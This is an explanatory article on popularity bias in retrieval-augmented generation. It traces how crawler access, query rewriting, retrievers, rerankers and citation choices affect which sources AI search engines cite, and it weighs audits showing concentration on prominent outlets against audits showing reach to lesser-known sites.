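# Popularity bias in retrieval-augmented generation and which sources models cite

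## How a retrieval pipeline chooses its sources

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by finding documents with a search step, placing them in a language model's input, and having the model write its answer from them. Generative search engines such as Perplexity, ChatGPT with web search and Google's AI Overviews do this over the public web and link to the pages they used. They usually offer only a handful of links, so they make most of the choice that an ordinary results page, with its many links, leaves to the reader.

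Researchers want to know whether a retrieval pipeline favours sources that are already prominent, as measured by traffic, links, followers or citations. The pipeline chooses sources in stages, and each stage can bias the result in a different way. The question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's guide for website owners, can illustrate this.

### Which pages are available at all

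Before a search system can retrieve a page, a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) has to visit it, and the search company has to store it in its index. Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may read which parts of their site, but a crawler can ignore it. OpenAI runs one crawler for search and another for training data. It tells site owners that if they opt out of the search crawler, their pages will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except as navigational links. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in the index and qualify to appear with a text snippet, and the owner must include the site through Search Console, Google's dashboard for websites.

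In news, this step often works against big publishers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check classes as reliable with 710 that it classes as misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. The 60% overstates how many outlets are missing from AI answers, because a site can bar a training crawler and still allow search crawlers. But about 39% of the reputable sites barred PerplexityBot, Perplexity's search crawler, in January 2025.

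Startups behave differently from publishers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 startup websites and found three that barred an AI search crawler. The researchers sell measurements of visibility in AI answers, and they warn that their figures are not comparable with those for publishers. Still, the incentives differ, because a startup's website exists to attract visitors, while a newspaper can sell its archive.

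Access alone can make a well-known publisher a leading source in one engine and absent from another, however each engine ranks pages. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC News stories. The chatbots used markedly different pools of sources, and the researchers warn that a chatbot whose maker has a more permissive crawling agreement with the BBC starts with an advantage. The British think tank IPPR reported in *Revealed* that Google's AI Overviews used the BBC as a source for 52.5% of news queries and Perplexity for 36%, while ChatGPT did not use it. Perplexity used the BBC even though the broadcaster blocks its crawlers, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*.

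### From the question to the searches

The engine usually writes its own searches instead of using the user's exact words. For the lawn question, Google says its model might run separate searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. Google calls this query fan-out.

Query rewriting is the first step where the model's training can affect which sources are chosen. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet service to the small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini through the companies' APIs, which return the searches along with the answer. ChatGPT's model turned each question into about four keyword searches and kept 43% of the user's words. In 28% of the searches, it added a brand the user had not mentioned.

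Researchers asked a model, with search switched off, which brands it would recommend for each question. With search on, the same model included a brand in its searches in 67% of cases if the brand was on that list, compared with 11% for other brands. A well-known brand can therefore gain an advantage before the system retrieves any documents. For example, a model that associates weeds with one brand of herbicide would search for that brand and mostly find pages about it.

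It is unclear how far this generalises. Gemini's model added a brand to only 5% of its searches. ChatGPT's model did so in 28% of its searches on the first set of questions, but in 3% on a second set about niche business software from vendors it barely knew. All of these questions are commercial, so brands are an obvious thing to search for.

### Finding candidates

The retriever then scores the whole collection against each search and returns the top few documents. Older retrievers match words. Their standard formula, BM25, gives a page points for containing the words of the search, with more points for rare words, less for each repetition and a discount for length. A page called "Pulling dandelions by hand" may score poorly on a search for "remove weeds without chemicals" because the two share hardly any words. The BM25 score does not depend on who published the page.

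The newer kind of retriever uses embeddings. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the retriever returns the pages whose lists are closest to the search query's. This method has a good chance of finding the dandelion page.

Embedding retrievers can learn a preference for certain documents from their training data, which consists largely of questions paired with documents that annotators marked as relevant. Annotators look at only a small part of a collection. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, asked whether a retriever learns to favour the kind of document that gets marked, whatever the question. They first deliberately built such a preference into the training data by putting a meaningless tag in front of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others, then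 trained two small retrievers on the result. In a test where the tag was unrelated to relevance, relevant documents without it had become harder to find. BM25, which is not trained on relevance labels, showed no such effect.

For three strong retrievers trained on ordinary data, a simple classifier that saw only a document's embedding, and no query, could on most datasets tell documents that annotators had marked relevant from documents nobody had judged. A search test then paired Wikipedia paragraphs that scored high on the classifier with otherwise similar paragraphs that scored low, using questions generated for both. All three retrievers found the high-scoring paragraphs substantially more easily, while the gap was much smaller for BM25.

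The documents that annotators had marked tended to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while niche, fragmentary or very technical texts went unjudged. This is a preference for a type of document, so a thorough explainer on an unknown blog would benefit too. But well-known subjects probably attract more thorough explainers, so the preference is likely to help them more. Embedding search also produces hubs, documents whose embeddings lie near those of many unrelated queries, so they are retrieved repeatedly.

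Commercial engines add ranking signals that outsiders cannot see. Google states that its AI features rely on the core ranking systems of ordinary Search. Chen and Koudas compared pages of the same website and found that a page one standard deviation higher in the number of sites linking to it received 33.7% more citations from Gemini, but only 3.7% more from ChatGPT. They counted the links after the citations, so some of the links may be a result of the citations. For ChatGPT, closeness in meaning predicted a page's rank better than word matching did, but both predicted it weakly, and most of the ordering remains unexplained.

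### Reranking, reading and citing

Many systems then apply a reranker, a slower model that reads the search query together with each page on the short list and puts the list in a better order. If the retriever missed the local nursery's page about moss, for example, the reranker cannot recover it.

ChatGPT's search returns one reranked list per call, and the model sometimes makes several calls. In Chen and Koudas's data, it consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list, 12.2% at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5% at ranks 11 to 20. A page that turned up in several calls had 10.8 times the odds of being cited, which would help pages about any brand the model keeps searching for.

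Which sources a model cites depends partly on the order in which it reads them. Chen and Koudas showed the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions, rotating the order so that each source appeared in every position. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57–59% of answers regardless of position. So on some models, anything that moves a prominent page up the list helps it get cited in two ways, through its higher rank and through its earlier position in the input. Familiarity also has a separate effect. At equal rank, websites that ChatGPT's model had named without searching had 1.60 times the odds of being cited.

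Still, the search steps appear to matter more than the final choice. All 22,315 URLs that ChatGPT cited in the replay came from its own searches. How often and how high a page appeared in those searches explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while all the page's own measured features explained 2.8%. Suzgun and colleagues similarly traced over 70% of chatbots' errors on news questions to retrieval, and found that the chatbots usually answered correctly once they had the right page. The Chen and Koudas figures come from small models accessed through APIs, and consumer apps may behave differently.

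### Prominent what, and compared with what?

A source can be prominent because of its subject, the document itself, or its publisher. A guide to dandelions, for example, covers a better-known plant than most weeds, may have links from hundreds of sites, and may appear in a national gardening magazine instead of on a nursery's blog. These kinds of prominence often go together, but the nursery might well have written the most-linked guide. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) similarly distinguishes the items that a system recommends from the providers who supply them and from the people or things that the items are about. An audit that counts website domains measures only publishers and provides little information about obscure subjects.

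Popularity bias means favouring prominent sources or subjects more than their relevance to the query warrants. Measuring it requires a baseline for how many citations each source should receive. Suppose ten gardening sites cover lawns, and one magazine receives 30 of every 100 citations. If the baseline is equal shares, the magazine gets three times its expected share. If the baseline is audience traffic, and the magazine has 40% of the visits, it gets less than its expected share. If the baseline is the share of pages that answer the questions well, and the magazine wrote 30% of them, there is no bias.

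Each of these baselines has a problem. Equal shares would give a spam site as much exposure as an expert's guide. Traffic assumes that existing popularity is deserved. Relevance fits the definition best, and Rampisela shows its appeal with the example of a system that recommended niche films to everyone, which would spread exposure more evenly but leave most viewers worse off. But somebody has to judge relevance, and the retriever experiments suggest that those judgements already favour mainstream material.

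Popularity bias at one moment also differs from a Matthew effect, in which attention already received brings more attention. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "For unto every one that hath shall be given". In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, he drew on interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that eminent scientists get disproportionate credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work, mainly when they collaborate or independently make the same discovery.

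Merton thought the effect was unfair to unknown scientists but not all bad, because a famous name on a paper may get a new idea noticed in a literature where most papers find few readers. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (Färber, Coutinho and Yuan, 2023) describes how search can add a feedback loop, since researchers tend to cite the papers at the top of the results, and those papers then weigh more in later rankings.

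### Measuring concentration

All of these questions concern exposure, the share of retrieval slots, citations or reader attention that a source receives. The older way to study it in search systems is retrievability, which Azzopardi and Vinay, in *Retrievability*, introduced in 2008. In a related paper, *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, they borrowed the underlying idea from transport planning, where the matter of interest is how easily people can reach a place. Take a large set of queries and count how often a document makes the top *k* results:

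retrievability of *d* = (number of queries that return *d* in the top *k*) / (number of queries)

A page that reaches the top ten for 30 of 1,000 queries has a retrievability of 0.03. The measure is easy to compute because it needs no relevance judgements, but this also means that a page may score low because it is relevant to few of the queries.

Two indices summarise how unequal a set of scores or citation counts is. The Gini index adds up the differences between every pair of sources and scales the result by the number of sources *n* and the total count:

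Gini = (sum of |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| over all pairs) / (*n* × total)

It runs from 0, when all sources have the same count, to nearly 1, when one source out of very many has everything. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared shares:

HHI = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + … + *sₙ*²

Its reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the effective number of sources, meaning the number of equal-sized sources that would give the same index.

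Suppose an engine cites four sources 1, 1, 2 and 6 times. The differences between the six pairs are 0, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. Dividing by 40 (4 sources × 10 citations) gives a Gini of 0.40. The shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and their squares add up to an HHI of 0.42, or 4,200 on the 10,000-point scale that uses percentages. The effective number of sources is 1/0.42, about 2.4. If the calculation also includes six sites that the engine could have cited but didn't, the HHI stays at 0.42 but the Gini rises to 0.76, so a Gini is hard to interpret without knowing which sources it includes.

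In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) applied the Gini index to retrieval systems. They used about 101,000 real Bing queries, 8.8 million passages and a version of retrievability that gives more weight to higher ranks. BM25 spread exposure least evenly, with a Gini of 0.47, while an embedding retriever that searched the whole collection scored 0.40. When the same embedding model only reranked BM25's top 100 results, the figure was 0.45, so most of the first stage's inequality remained. These results are compatible with Valentini and colleagues' finding that BM25 was the less biased method, because the two studies measured different things. Valentini and colleagues measured how easily each system finds relevant documents of a disfavoured type, whereas Chang and colleagues measured how evenly it exposes all documents, relevant or not.

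Chang and colleagues doubt that the overall Gini coefficient measures bias, since some documents are useful for more queries than others. They therefore sorted the queries into 5,000 groups of similar questions, calculated the coefficient within each group, and averaged the results. Of the systems compared, SPLADE, which learns its own word weights, had the most even exposure overall (0.39) but the least even within groups (0.31).

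Some observers conclude that AI search entrenches prominent sources. They can point to IPPR's finding, reported by Tobitt, that on average 34% of each tool's journalistic citations go to a single news brand. Others think AI search reaches lesser-known sources, and Google says in *AI features and your website* that its AI features link to a broader range of sites than classic search does. Still others accept that AI search favours known sources and consider this a reasonable safeguard for quality.

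## The case that AI search favours prominent sources

The evidence for this view comes mostly from audits. Researchers put many questions to generative search engines, or collect answers that users have received, and count how often the answers cite each source. They usually find that a small group of sources receives a large share of the citations. The more useful audits also compare citations with traffic or followers, because popularity bias has to be measured against a baseline.

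### A few outlets take most news citations

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) uses data from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search models and vote for the better answer. The conversations date from March to May 2025 and involve 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 9% were to news sites.

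OpenAI's models concentrated their news citations the most, with 67.3% going to their 20 most-cited outlets and 22.8% to Reuters alone. The top 20 received 31.9% of news citations from Google's models and 28.5% from Perplexity's. OpenAI also had the highest Gini index, at 0.83, but Perplexity's was higher than Google's, at 0.77 compared with 0.69. Yang attributes this to Perplexity's long tail of rarely cited sites. Its models cited 1,430 different news sites, compared with 881 for Google's and 707 for OpenAI's, and many of Perplexity's appeared only once or twice.

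The effective number of sources is less sensitive to this. Yang's published shares imply about 12 equal-sized outlets for OpenAI's models, but at least 75 for Google's and 90 for Perplexity's. On this measure, only the citations from OpenAI's models were highly concentrated. Newer systems still cite sources unequally, though. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found Gini values from 0.67 for Perplexity to 0.78 for Google's AI Mode in early 2026, counting all kinds of websites on commercial subjects.

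Yang describes a winner-take-all dynamic in which established brands gain ever more visibility. But seven weeks of data can't show a trend, and Yang did not compare citations with audiences, so it is unclear whether Reuters' 22.8% is more than a sensible baseline would predict. Reuters and the Associated Press (second, with 12.2%) are also news agencies that supply stories to other outlets, so an engine looking for the original report will often end up at one of them. Licensing deals may also affect which sources are cited, as Suzgun and colleagues warned about the BBC.

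Quality is another possible explanation. Yang matched the outlets to published reliability ratings and found that OpenAI, whose news citations were the most concentrated, also cited high-quality sources most often. These sources received 96.2% of its news citations, compared with 92.2% for Google and 89.7% for Perplexity. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets was significantly associated with the user's vote, so votes of this kind give companies little reason to change their sources.

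### Citations compared with audiences

Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, make the comparison with audiences that Yang's study lacks. They identified the owners of 9,761 news outlets from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, took estimates of each outlet's visits from the analytics company SimilarWeb, and calculated the HHI of news traffic in 77 countries. Grouping by owner matters because one company may run dozens of outlets. In the median country, concentration by owner was 1.30 times concentration by outlet.

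The citation counts came from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data. Ahrefs runs millions of questions through AI platforms, some of them taken from the "People also ask" boxes in Google's results, and stores the answers. Carragher and Carley compared the HHI of citations with the HHI of traffic over the same outlets, separately for each country and each AI system. A ratio of 1 would mean that the system's citations are as concentrated as the public's visits. The table gives the median ratio across countries.

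| AI system | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner | Countries with a ratio above 1 (by outlet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

They repeated the test on the AI Search Arena data and got ratios of 1.60 to 1.76 by outlet. Those data covered at most 31 countries per system, and the uncertainty ranges were wide.

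Carragher and Carley considered a scenario in which all the traffic US news outlets get from ordinary search results came through AI Overviews instead, and readers visited outlets in proportion to how often the Overviews cited them. The concentration of US news traffic would rise by 33.3%. By comparison, Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised the same measure of concentration by 9.9%. In the median country, the AI scenario would increase concentration by 26.3%.

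The scenario's weak point is that readers may not follow the citations. Carragher and Carley cite an estimate that people click about one AI citation link in twenty, so AI Overviews might instead reduce visits to every outlet. The researchers say that only data collected over time could show whether traffic follows citations, and they present their AI results as hypotheses to test.

They also concede that AI systems cite few sources by design, which may make some extra concentration unavoidable. Part of this is chance. Suppose an engine picked outlets strictly in proportion to their traffic, whose HHI is *H*. After *N* independent citations, the expected HHI of the citations would be:

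expected HHI = *H* + (1 − *H*) / *N*

If *H* for traffic is 0.17, close to the median that Carragher and Carley found by owner in countries with good data, chance alone would give an *H* of 0.21 for 20 citations, or 1.24 times the traffic figure. With 1,000 citations, the ratio would be almost exactly 1. Chance could therefore explain Grok's ratio in a country whose outlets received very few citations, but it can't plausibly explain Gemini's in a country where they received many. The ratio also shrank when the researchers included more small outlets in each country, although it stayed above 1.

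Another limitation is that Ahrefs' question set is proprietary and leans towards English and the United States. English-language outlets received 61.9% of the citations but only 40.1% of the traffic. Among these outlets alone, the extra concentration was somewhat smaller when measured by outlet and the same when measured by owner. Ownership labels cover only 28.8% of the news sites, although those sites receive 70.1% of the traffic.

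### Concentrated on which outlets?

A more serious difficulty for this view is that the outlets AI systems favour often don't have the largest audiences. The outlet that AI systems cited most was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. Across 15 countries, public-service broadcasters' median share of citations was lower than their share of traffic, ranging from 0.01 times that share on Gemini to 0.69 times on Grok, although the shortfall was statistically clear only for Gemini and Copilot. This may be partly because many reputable publishers block AI crawlers.

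The AI systems did agree with one another. Carragher and Carley ranked the outlets in each country by citations and by traffic. The median correlation between one system's ranking and the traffic ranking was 0.51. If traffic were all that two systems had in common, their rankings should correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26, but the actual figure was 0.65. So the systems seem to share preferences that audience size doesn't explain, perhaps because they learned from similar text or draw on similar search indexes. They could still be favouring prominent outlets if prominence is measured by links or mentions instead of visits, but Carragher and Carley did not test this.

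With Ahrefs' mostly English questions, no system cited state-controlled outlets more than their traffic would predict. Carragher and Carley also used AI Search Arena, where about 40% of prompts are in other languages, to study people who asked in their country's national language and received citations to its own outlets. In these cases, state-controlled outlets received 1.01 times their traffic share, while commercial outlets of matching size received 0.61 times theirs. The ratio of these two numbers gives the paper's headline figure, that AI systems cite state media 1.65 times as much as comparable commercial media. The gap therefore comes mainly from commercial outlets being cited less than their traffic would predict.

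State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to a country's outlets when people asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as English prompts did, and Mandarin prompts produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media. Russia and China account for 1,726 of the 2,961 citations, so they dominate this result. Several other countries have hardly any data. Ukraine's state media, for example, received 87 times their expected citations because of a single link.

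### People and brands with a following

Comparing individual authors avoids some of the problems with comparing news outlets, because the authors all publish on one platform and write about the same subject. Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat (2026), in *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search*, studied 44 "Web3 enterprises", organisations that build products on blockchains. Each has a community of creators who promote it on the social network X. The company Kaito ranked the top 100 creators for each enterprise by a proprietary influence score. The researchers asked several engines three questions about each enterprise and checked whether the answers cited ranked creators.

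The models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity returned no links to X when accessed through their APIs. The results therefore come from Perplexity's own website and from Grok, which belongs to the same group as X. The researchers ran Grok once with the whole web available and once with X alone.

Their first measure is the top-10 advantage:

top-10 advantage = (average share of citations per creator, ranks 1–10) − (average share per creator, ranks 51–100)

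Suppose an engine cites ranked creators five times, with three citations going to the top ten, one to the middle group and one to the bottom half. The top ten creators average 6% of the citations each and the bottom half 0.4%, so the advantage is 5.6 percentage points. The maximum advantage is 10 points, if the top ten get all the citations.

Alipour and colleagues found that the top ten creators had an average advantage in citation share of 4.3 percentage points on Grok, 4.8 on Perplexity and 7.2 on Grok restricted to X. The paper defines this share as a fraction of all citations, but the figures are only consistent if it is a fraction of citations to ranked creators. Otherwise the top ten would hold at least 48% of Perplexity's citations, when X as a whole supplied only 34%. On this reading the skew is strong, since the top ten received at least 43% of these citations on Grok, compared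 with 10% under an even split. The finding rests on little data, however, because only 3.6% of Perplexity's sources matched a ranked creator, and 15% of Grok's when it searched only X.

The second measure compares the citations with random draws. A cited creator earns three points for a top-ten rank, two for ranks 11 to 50 and one for ranks 51 to 100, and the researchers divide the total by the maximum possible. With 100 creators, a random draw earns 1.6 points on average, or 53% of the maximum. The engines scored 9.0 to 9.9 percentage points above this baseline, which Alipour and colleagues call "amplification beyond chance".

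The random draws give every creator the same chance, however much they post. But an engine retrieves posts, so someone who writes ten posts about an enterprise has more chances of a citation than someone who writes one. Posting also affected the ranking. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* explained that Kaito's leaderboard gave people points for posting about crypto, and that their standing also depended on how many influential accounts followed them.

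Posting volume alone could produce an uplift about as large as the one in the study. As a rough calculation, suppose that, compared with the bottom half of creators, the top ten post three times as often and the middle group twice as often. An engine that picked posts at random would then score 62.5% of the maximum, 9.2 points above the uniform baseline. The same posting pattern would give the top ten an advantage of only 1.25 points, so it wouldn't explain the top-10 result. For volume alone to produce the 4.3 points found for Grok, the top ten would have to post about eight and a half times as often as every other ranked creator. That may be possible in a community that earns points for posting, but the study did not count posts.

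The uniform baseline can show that engines cite high-ranked creators more than low-ranked ones, but showing that engines amplify the prominence these creators already have would need a baseline of posts or views. A regression in the same study has a similar weakness. It found that cited creators with more followers ranked higher, but the ranking is Kaito's, which took followers into account. The study also notes that the leaderboard may have its own biases and that Web3 may not resemble other fields.

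Repeating the audit would be difficult. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) reported in January that X had banned apps that pay people to post. Kaito said it would close its incentivised leaderboards, according to Unchained's *X bans incentivized posting apps prompting shakeup in crypto engagement platforms*.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people search for its name on Google. The most popular fifth of brands received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand. Web search made almost no difference. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.89 more answers per 100 with web search on, and in 0.87 more with it off. The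 study did not assess whether popular brands deserved the mentions, and it covers only brands that at least one engine had named five times or more.

### What the answer takes from its sources

A citation list may look more varied than the answer above it. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined both by running 11,000 questions through Google AI Overviews, ordinary Google search, GPT-4o-mini with web search, and Perplexity's search with a Grok model. They sorted the cited websites into categories.

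| Share of citations | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

GPT-4o-mini cited encyclopedias at about two and a half times their share of ordinary Google results, and it almost never cited social media. Perplexity also left out social media, but its share for encyclopedias was only slightly above Google's. AI Overviews were much closer to ordinary search. Their 100 most-cited websites overlapped with Google's by 68%, compared with only 25% for GPT-4o-mini.

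Wikipedia was the most-cited website in every system, but it appeared more often in ordinary Google results (for 81% of questions) than in answers from GPT-4o-mini (49%) or AI Overviews (28%). A Google results page has nine or ten links, while GPT-4o-mini gave about three, so each Wikipedia link made up a larger share of GPT-4o-mini's list.

The choice of questions inflates all of these figures. The questions come from Natural Questions, a Google dataset from around 2018 that pairs real searches with a Wikipedia page from the top results, so Wikipedia was bound to do well. The comparison between systems is more reliable because they all received the same questions.

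To see which sources the answers actually used, Huang and colleagues had a language model break the answers to 1,100 questions per system into single facts. They divided each cited page into passages of about 100 words and used a second model to estimate how likely each passage was to support each fact. A page's score for a fact was the score of its best passage, and its coverage was its average score across the facts. They then compared each page's coverage with the average for all the pages cited in the same answer.

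Wikipedia scored above average in all three AI systems, by 2.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.4 for AI Overviews and 9.6 for Perplexity. Social media and forums scored 22.1 points below average in AI Overviews. Google's summaries therefore cite Reddit and similar sites but take comparatively little from them, so a reader who judges an answer's variety by its links would overestimate it. Huang and colleagues conclude that bias in the choice of sources grows when the system writes its answer.

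This supports the claim that AI search favours reference works over what ordinary people write, but it is weaker evidence that it favours prominent websites in general. Reddit is not obscure, since it appeared in 42% of ordinary Google results. The educational site Khan Academy fared even worse than Reddit, although on only 21 citations, and government sites scored below average in all three systems. Low coverage also doesn't mean that the system treated a source unfairly, since the page may have been irrelevant or may have repeated what a better one said.

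The method scores each page by its best passage, so long pages have more chances to score well. This flaw may affect the Wikipedia result. Pages under 200 words appeared to be under-used by 13.4 points for GPT-4o-mini and 17.7 for AI Overviews. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all passages in a smaller sample, the gap for short pages almost vanished, going from −21.7 points to −1.1 for AI Overviews. Forum posts are usually much shorter than Wikipedia articles, so the gap between the two may also shrink, but the researchers did not report that test.

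## The case that AI search reaches lesser-known sources

Researchers who reach the opposite conclusion mostly use a different baseline. They send the same questions to AI engines and ordinary search engines, then compare the sites each returns. This comparison is sensible because most people would otherwise use ordinary search, which also gives most of its links to a small number of sites. An AI engine could cite a few famous sites very often and still give small sites a larger share of its links than Google does.

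Three audits provide most of the evidence. All of them found that AI engines cite many sites that ordinary search results leave out, but their findings differ on how much less popular those sites are.

### More sites, more evenly spread

In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI engines and through Google and Bing. About a quarter of the queries were trending keywords, and most of the rest were questions that Google suggests next to its results. They measured the popularity of the cited websites using Tranco, a public ranking in which 1 is the most popular site.

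| Engine | Gini index | Median Tranco rank | Mean Tranco rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (ordinary) | 0.87 | 746 | 41,428 |
| Bing (ordinary) | 0.89 | 2,412 | 48,125 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 713 | 40,442 |
| Perplexity | 0.83 | 1,362 | 48,208 |
| Google AI Mode | 0.85 | 1,809 | 43,119 |
| Grok | 0.76 | 2,507 | 42,847 |
| Gemini | 0.77 | 3,805 | 64,121 |
| Copilot | 0.86 | 3,912 | 69,054 |

All six AI engines had a lower Gini index than both ordinary engines, Google and Bing. Of all the domains in the results, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' answers, 38% appeared in both kinds of engine, and the remaining quarter appeared only in Google or Bing. This was the case even though the AI engines averaged only 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 on an ordinary results page.

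The Gini result is weaker than it looks, though. When the researchers resampled the queries to see how much of the difference could be chance, only Gemini and Grok differed clearly from both ordinary engines. ChatGPT differed clearly from Google but not from Bing, and the other three AI engines did not differ clearly from either. Gemini and Grok also cited the fewest sources. Grok gave no sources in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%.

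An engine can have a lower Gini index simply because it cites less often. Suppose an engine cites 100 sites 100 times each and another 1,000 sites once each. Its index is 0.82. If it cites a tenth as often with the same preferences, the 100 favourites get ten citations each and about 100 of the small sites get one. The other 900 get none and drop out of the calculation. The index falls to 0.41, although the engine is no more likely to favour small sites than before. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that low citation counts partly explain the result for Gemini and Grok.

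The 37% figure has a similar weakness. It compares the pooled results of six AI engines with the first results page of two ordinary search engines, so a site that an AI engine finds counts as unique to AI search even if it is on Google's second page. Any six engines would probably find many domains that two others miss.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every AI engine except ChatGPT tends to return less popular sites than ordinary search. Their medians support this when compared with Google but not with Bing. The median sites for ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Mode were all more popular than Bing's, and Grok's was about as popular. Only Copilot and Gemini cited clearly less popular sites than both Google and Bing. Although Copilot is part of Bing, its median site ranked 1,500 places lower than that of Bing's ordinary results. The paper also lists each engine's difference from Google and Bing,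 but several of those figures do not match its own means.

Only about half of the domains had a Tranco rank, and the unranked ones are probably the most obscure. But the unranked share was 49% for Google and between 43% and 55% for the AI engines, so including those sites would probably not change the comparison much.

When an AI engine and an ordinary search engine chose the same domain, the ordinary engine most often ranked it first. The top position accounted for 23% of shared domains in Bing and 15% in Google, compared with 10% if they were spread evenly over ten positions. So AI engines add unfamiliar sites to their answers but still cite sites that rank highly in ordinary search.

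### Who gets the first link

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to ordinary Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They compared the 7,439 queries for which all three gave sources. The average number of sources was similar, at 8.75 for ordinary search, 9.24 for AI Overviews and 9.68 for Gemini, so the comparison avoids the problem of unequal citation counts.

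The most valuable position, the first source, went to one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. This is the strongest single result for the view that AI search reaches lesser-known sources.

The gap is much smaller when all sources are counted, not only the first. The top 1,000 websites supplied 37.8% of the sources in ordinary search, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. Ordinary Google Search places popular sites near the top, while AI Overviews use them almost as much but put them first less often. The order still matters to publishers because an AI Overview displays three sources, and readers have to click to see the rest.

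Counts of distinct domains show the same pattern. Ordinary search returned the most distinct domains from the top 10,000 websites, and Gemini returned the most from outside the top 10,000. AI Overviews returned more distinct domains than ordinary search only from outside the top 100,000.

Grossman and colleagues also compared sources for the same query, accounting for the type of site. Both AI systems were significantly less likely than ordinary search to cite popular sites. The difference was largest for sites ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, which get a lot of traffic but aren't necessarily household names, so some of the sites cited less often are fairly obscure themselves.

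Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, or Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which block one of Google's AI crawlers, so part of its shift towards smaller sites comes from blocked access, not ranking. AI Overviews cited Google's own websites, including YouTube, more often than ordinary search did, and also made more use of the New York Times, Politico and AP News when Grossman and colleagues asked what individual US politicians are known for.

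### Different sites of similar popularity

The first page of Google's results is a narrow baseline, since a site can rank below it. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, therefore collected Google's first 100 results. In September 2025, they compared Google's ordinary results with five AI systems for 4,706 queries on subjects including politics, science and shopping.

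On average, 53% of the domains in an AI Overview were not among Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were not in the top 100. Few people would scroll that far, so AI Overviews show readers sites they would otherwise have missed.

But these sites were not much less popular. The 1,000 most popular websites made up 38% of the domains in ordinary results and 34% in AI Overviews, while the top million made up 89% and 85%. Among the domains the other AI systems cited, the top million made up 81% to 86%.

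Among the sites that had a rank, the median was 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar model and 2,352 for ordinary Google search. It was 1,124 for a version of GPT-4o that decided when to search, so that system's typical ranked source was more popular than Google's. However, the GPT-4o system usually answered without searching and cited only 0.25 links per answer.

These results are compatible because a page's search rank depends on the question, while popularity belongs to the whole website. A national newspaper's old gardening column about moss may rank 150th on Google for a question about weeds. An AI Overview that cites the column is citing a low-ranked page from a well-known publisher.

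It is also normal for search engines to return different results. Grossman and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to top results. AI Overviews scored 0.23 against ordinary Google search, and Gemini scored 0.21. Google and Bing scored lower, at 0.14, in a sample of 100 queries. An AI engine can therefore cite different sources from Google's without favouring small sites.

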